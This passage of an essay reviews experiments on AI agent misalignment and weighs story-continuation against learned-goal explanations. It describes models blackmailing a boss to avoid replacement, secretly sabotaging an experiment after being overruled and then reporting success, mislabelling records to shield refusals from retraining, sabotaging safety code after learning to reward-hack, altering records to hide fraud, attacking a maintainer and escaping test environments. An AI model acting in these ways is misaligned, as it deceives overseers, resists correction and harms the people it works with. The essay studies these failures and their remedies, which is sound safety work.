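That is a strong claim for so little data. The researchers don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the reported averages and spreads also fit six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. If the added sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

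Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that GPT-4o's aggression reflected real survival instincts rather than strategic play in a game. But if the effect is real, it could equally mean that the model was matching the kind of text it seemed to be in. The prompts also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which invites a model to write as a character would.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. On a safe route, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied, but when the route crossed a poison zone, their compliance fell to 33 percent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time. The researchers warned in the prompt that an agent in the zone would die soon, but did not say whether it could reach the treasure first, so some agents may have stayed out because they expected to fail anyway.

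The study is better evidence for its suggestion that the behavior comes from human writing. People evolved to stay alive, and they often write about danger, scarcity and escape. A model that learns to predict this writing may pick up behavior that favors survival without having evolved to survive.

### What newer models did in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They placed each model in a simulated workplace where another AI played the people around it, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per model.

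In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. Its managers had overruled its objection to an experiment that it believed would stop another AI from withdrawing consent. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reported success and admitted the interference only when the project leader asked direct questions.

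Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team. This is limited evidence, since a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16 percent.

Some of the harm came from models helping their users. In a second scenario, the founder of a failed startup wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 created or changed company records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one of its other runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop acting. An agent that does this can be wrong about who is guilty, even though the warning may sound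 admirable here.

In the best-controlled experiment, models acting as judges read records in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, they read that developers would use "noncompliant" labels to train such refusals out of future models. In another, they read that developers would use "compliant" labels this way, so the correct answer would help preserve the refusals.

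Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of 90 calls when told that the correct label would weaken future refusals, but in only 3 percent when told that it would strengthen them. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 86 and 17 percent. Only the stated consequence changed, while the records and the correct answer stayed the same. This nearly fits the definition of a functional goal, because the models switched labels in a way that favored the same outcome.

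When the judges could decline to answer, Opus 4.8 usually did, but it still gave the wrong label in 17 percent of calls. A stricter definition of compliance worked much better and raised its correct answers to 92 percent with no option to decline. Lynch and colleagues chose records involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so GPT-5.5's much lower error rate (11 percent) doesn't show that it is a more honest judge in general.

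### Cheating that training rewards

Developers can also create harmful behavior by accident when they reward the wrong thing. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts.

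Ordinary safety training, based on chats, made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehavior in agent tasks. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehavior didn't appear. When the instructions described cheating as wrong, learning to cheat may also have taught the model to act like someone who does wrong things.

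### Stories, staged tests and learned goals

Boudry explains the blackmail, like deception, as a model continuing a story. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who points out that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. The same model placed in a romance novel will declare its undying love.

Anthropic's researchers have since found good evidence for a version of this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded Claude 4 for behavior like blackmail, and concluded that this was not the main cause. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When it was used as an email agent, it apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned from text from earlier in its training, including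 science fiction about dangerous AI.

Two results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though a drive to survive should not depend on the AI's name. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on stories about AI behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

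Krier and Boudry are therefore probably right about much of the blackmail. Boudry also says it is premature to infer deception from such behavior, but the explanation is less reassuring than that suggests. A blackmail letter in a novel stays in the novel, but an agent with an email account can send the one it writes, and sending it is the next step in the story.

Another objection is that the tests are too artificial to predict anything. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its researchers adjusted the blackmail prompts until two Claude models misbehaved often, left the models few alternatives, and put the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails. A model may expect the affair to matter, as a reader of a detective story expects a gun in the first chapter to go off later. In a real office, a model would see thousands of irrelevant messages and have more ways to object.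 The 96 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail its boss.

A model might also misbehave because it recognizes a test and plays along. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 in 500 runs to work out whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. If it had been playing along, it would have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. Lynch and colleagues add that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. Some models may therefore behave better in tests than in real use.

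Gemini 3.1 Pro is a possible exception. It wrote more often than any other model that it might be in a test, and it was almost the only one to sabotage the experiment secretly. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion and the sabotage are linked.

Experiments can separate the effect of a learned story from that of a learned goal by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Changing only the AI's name, and not its incentives, altered how often it misbehaved, which suggests that learned stories influenced its behavior. In the grading experiment, the labels changed with the incentive even though the records stayed the same. In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, misbehavior grew during training as the model learned to cheat, so the text it had been trained on beforehand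 can't fully explain the increase.

The story explanation can't be used to predict which motive a model will act on, because fiction contains characters with almost every motive. This is a problem even if, as a defender could reply, an AI secretly protecting its principles is also a familiar character. A model that consistently plays a character with a goal, changing its methods as the situation changes, has a functional goal for as long as it does so.

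### Does the explanation matter to the person harmed?

Some of the harm has happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The attack put his reputation at risk whether the agent was angry, was imitating angry people it had read about, or had learned that persistence earns rewards.

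Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on August 2. It then found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests to AI developers covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

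By December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that began in tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The legal dispute is about what the companies had to do to prevent harm, so neither side needs to show what the agents wanted.

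The explanation matters more to the engineers who have to prevent the next case. Better stories may help if a model is continuing a bad story, but if training rewarded cheating, the engineers have to correct the rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

### Reducing failures without settling what models value

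Kutasov and colleagues also compared several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4. Before retraining, its failure rate averaged 22 percent across three kinds of test, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

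A much smaller set of quite different examples worked equally well, with about 3 million tokens compared with 85 million in the large set. In these examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave careful advice but took no action itself. This set also produced better behavior in a broader assessment, which matters because training on scenarios similar to the tests can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

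AI can also do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

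A researcher can count how often a model flatters its users or attempts blackmail, change its training, and count again without knowing whether the model values anything. Engineers usually improve machines this way, and it answers the claim that alignment makes no sense for a system without intrinsic values. The main limit of this answer is that the failures were already "well-characterized", as the paper's title states, so somebody had worked out what to measure. The agents also worked on small models, and a method that succeeds there may fail on a larger one.

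### How the predictions of Boden, LeCun and Heylighen fared

These results don't contradict Boden's claim that machines don't want anything, because the experiments measured only what models do. But blackmail is a clear example of the unwelcome solutions she admitted machines might find. She also doubted that machines are intelligent enough for a takeover. None of these experiments tested that, but the models already understood enough about people to identify an embarrassing secret and use it.

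In the blueprint test, the models served a goal that people had given them, as LeCun and Zador predicted, and the employer lost its secrets as a result. As with Russell's coffee robot, the harm required no survival instinct. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same priorities, which looks more like self-preservation. LeCun and Zador could fairly say that this is not an instinct, since changes to a model's instructions and training can remove most of it. But they overlook that some effects of evolution can reach machines through human writing.

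LeCun also thought that engineers would correct a machine's faults as they found them, and Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example. However, finding the fault took deliberate testing, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before it understood the cause.

Heylighen made the most specific prediction, that a language model won't take unethical steps unless someone steers it toward harm. The researchers arranged the situation so that blackmail looked like the only option, but they never asked for it, and several models produced it in most runs. His account of how models select actions may still be right, because blackmail is a plausible next step in a story about a threatened machine and a compromising email.

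His optimism about training has held up better. He expected guardrails to stop wrongdoing as obvious as blackmail, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero for such behavior in Anthropic's tests. But Claude Opus 4.8 gave false labels in the grading experiment, where the wrongdoing was less obvious and the model could describe it as protecting an ethical principle.
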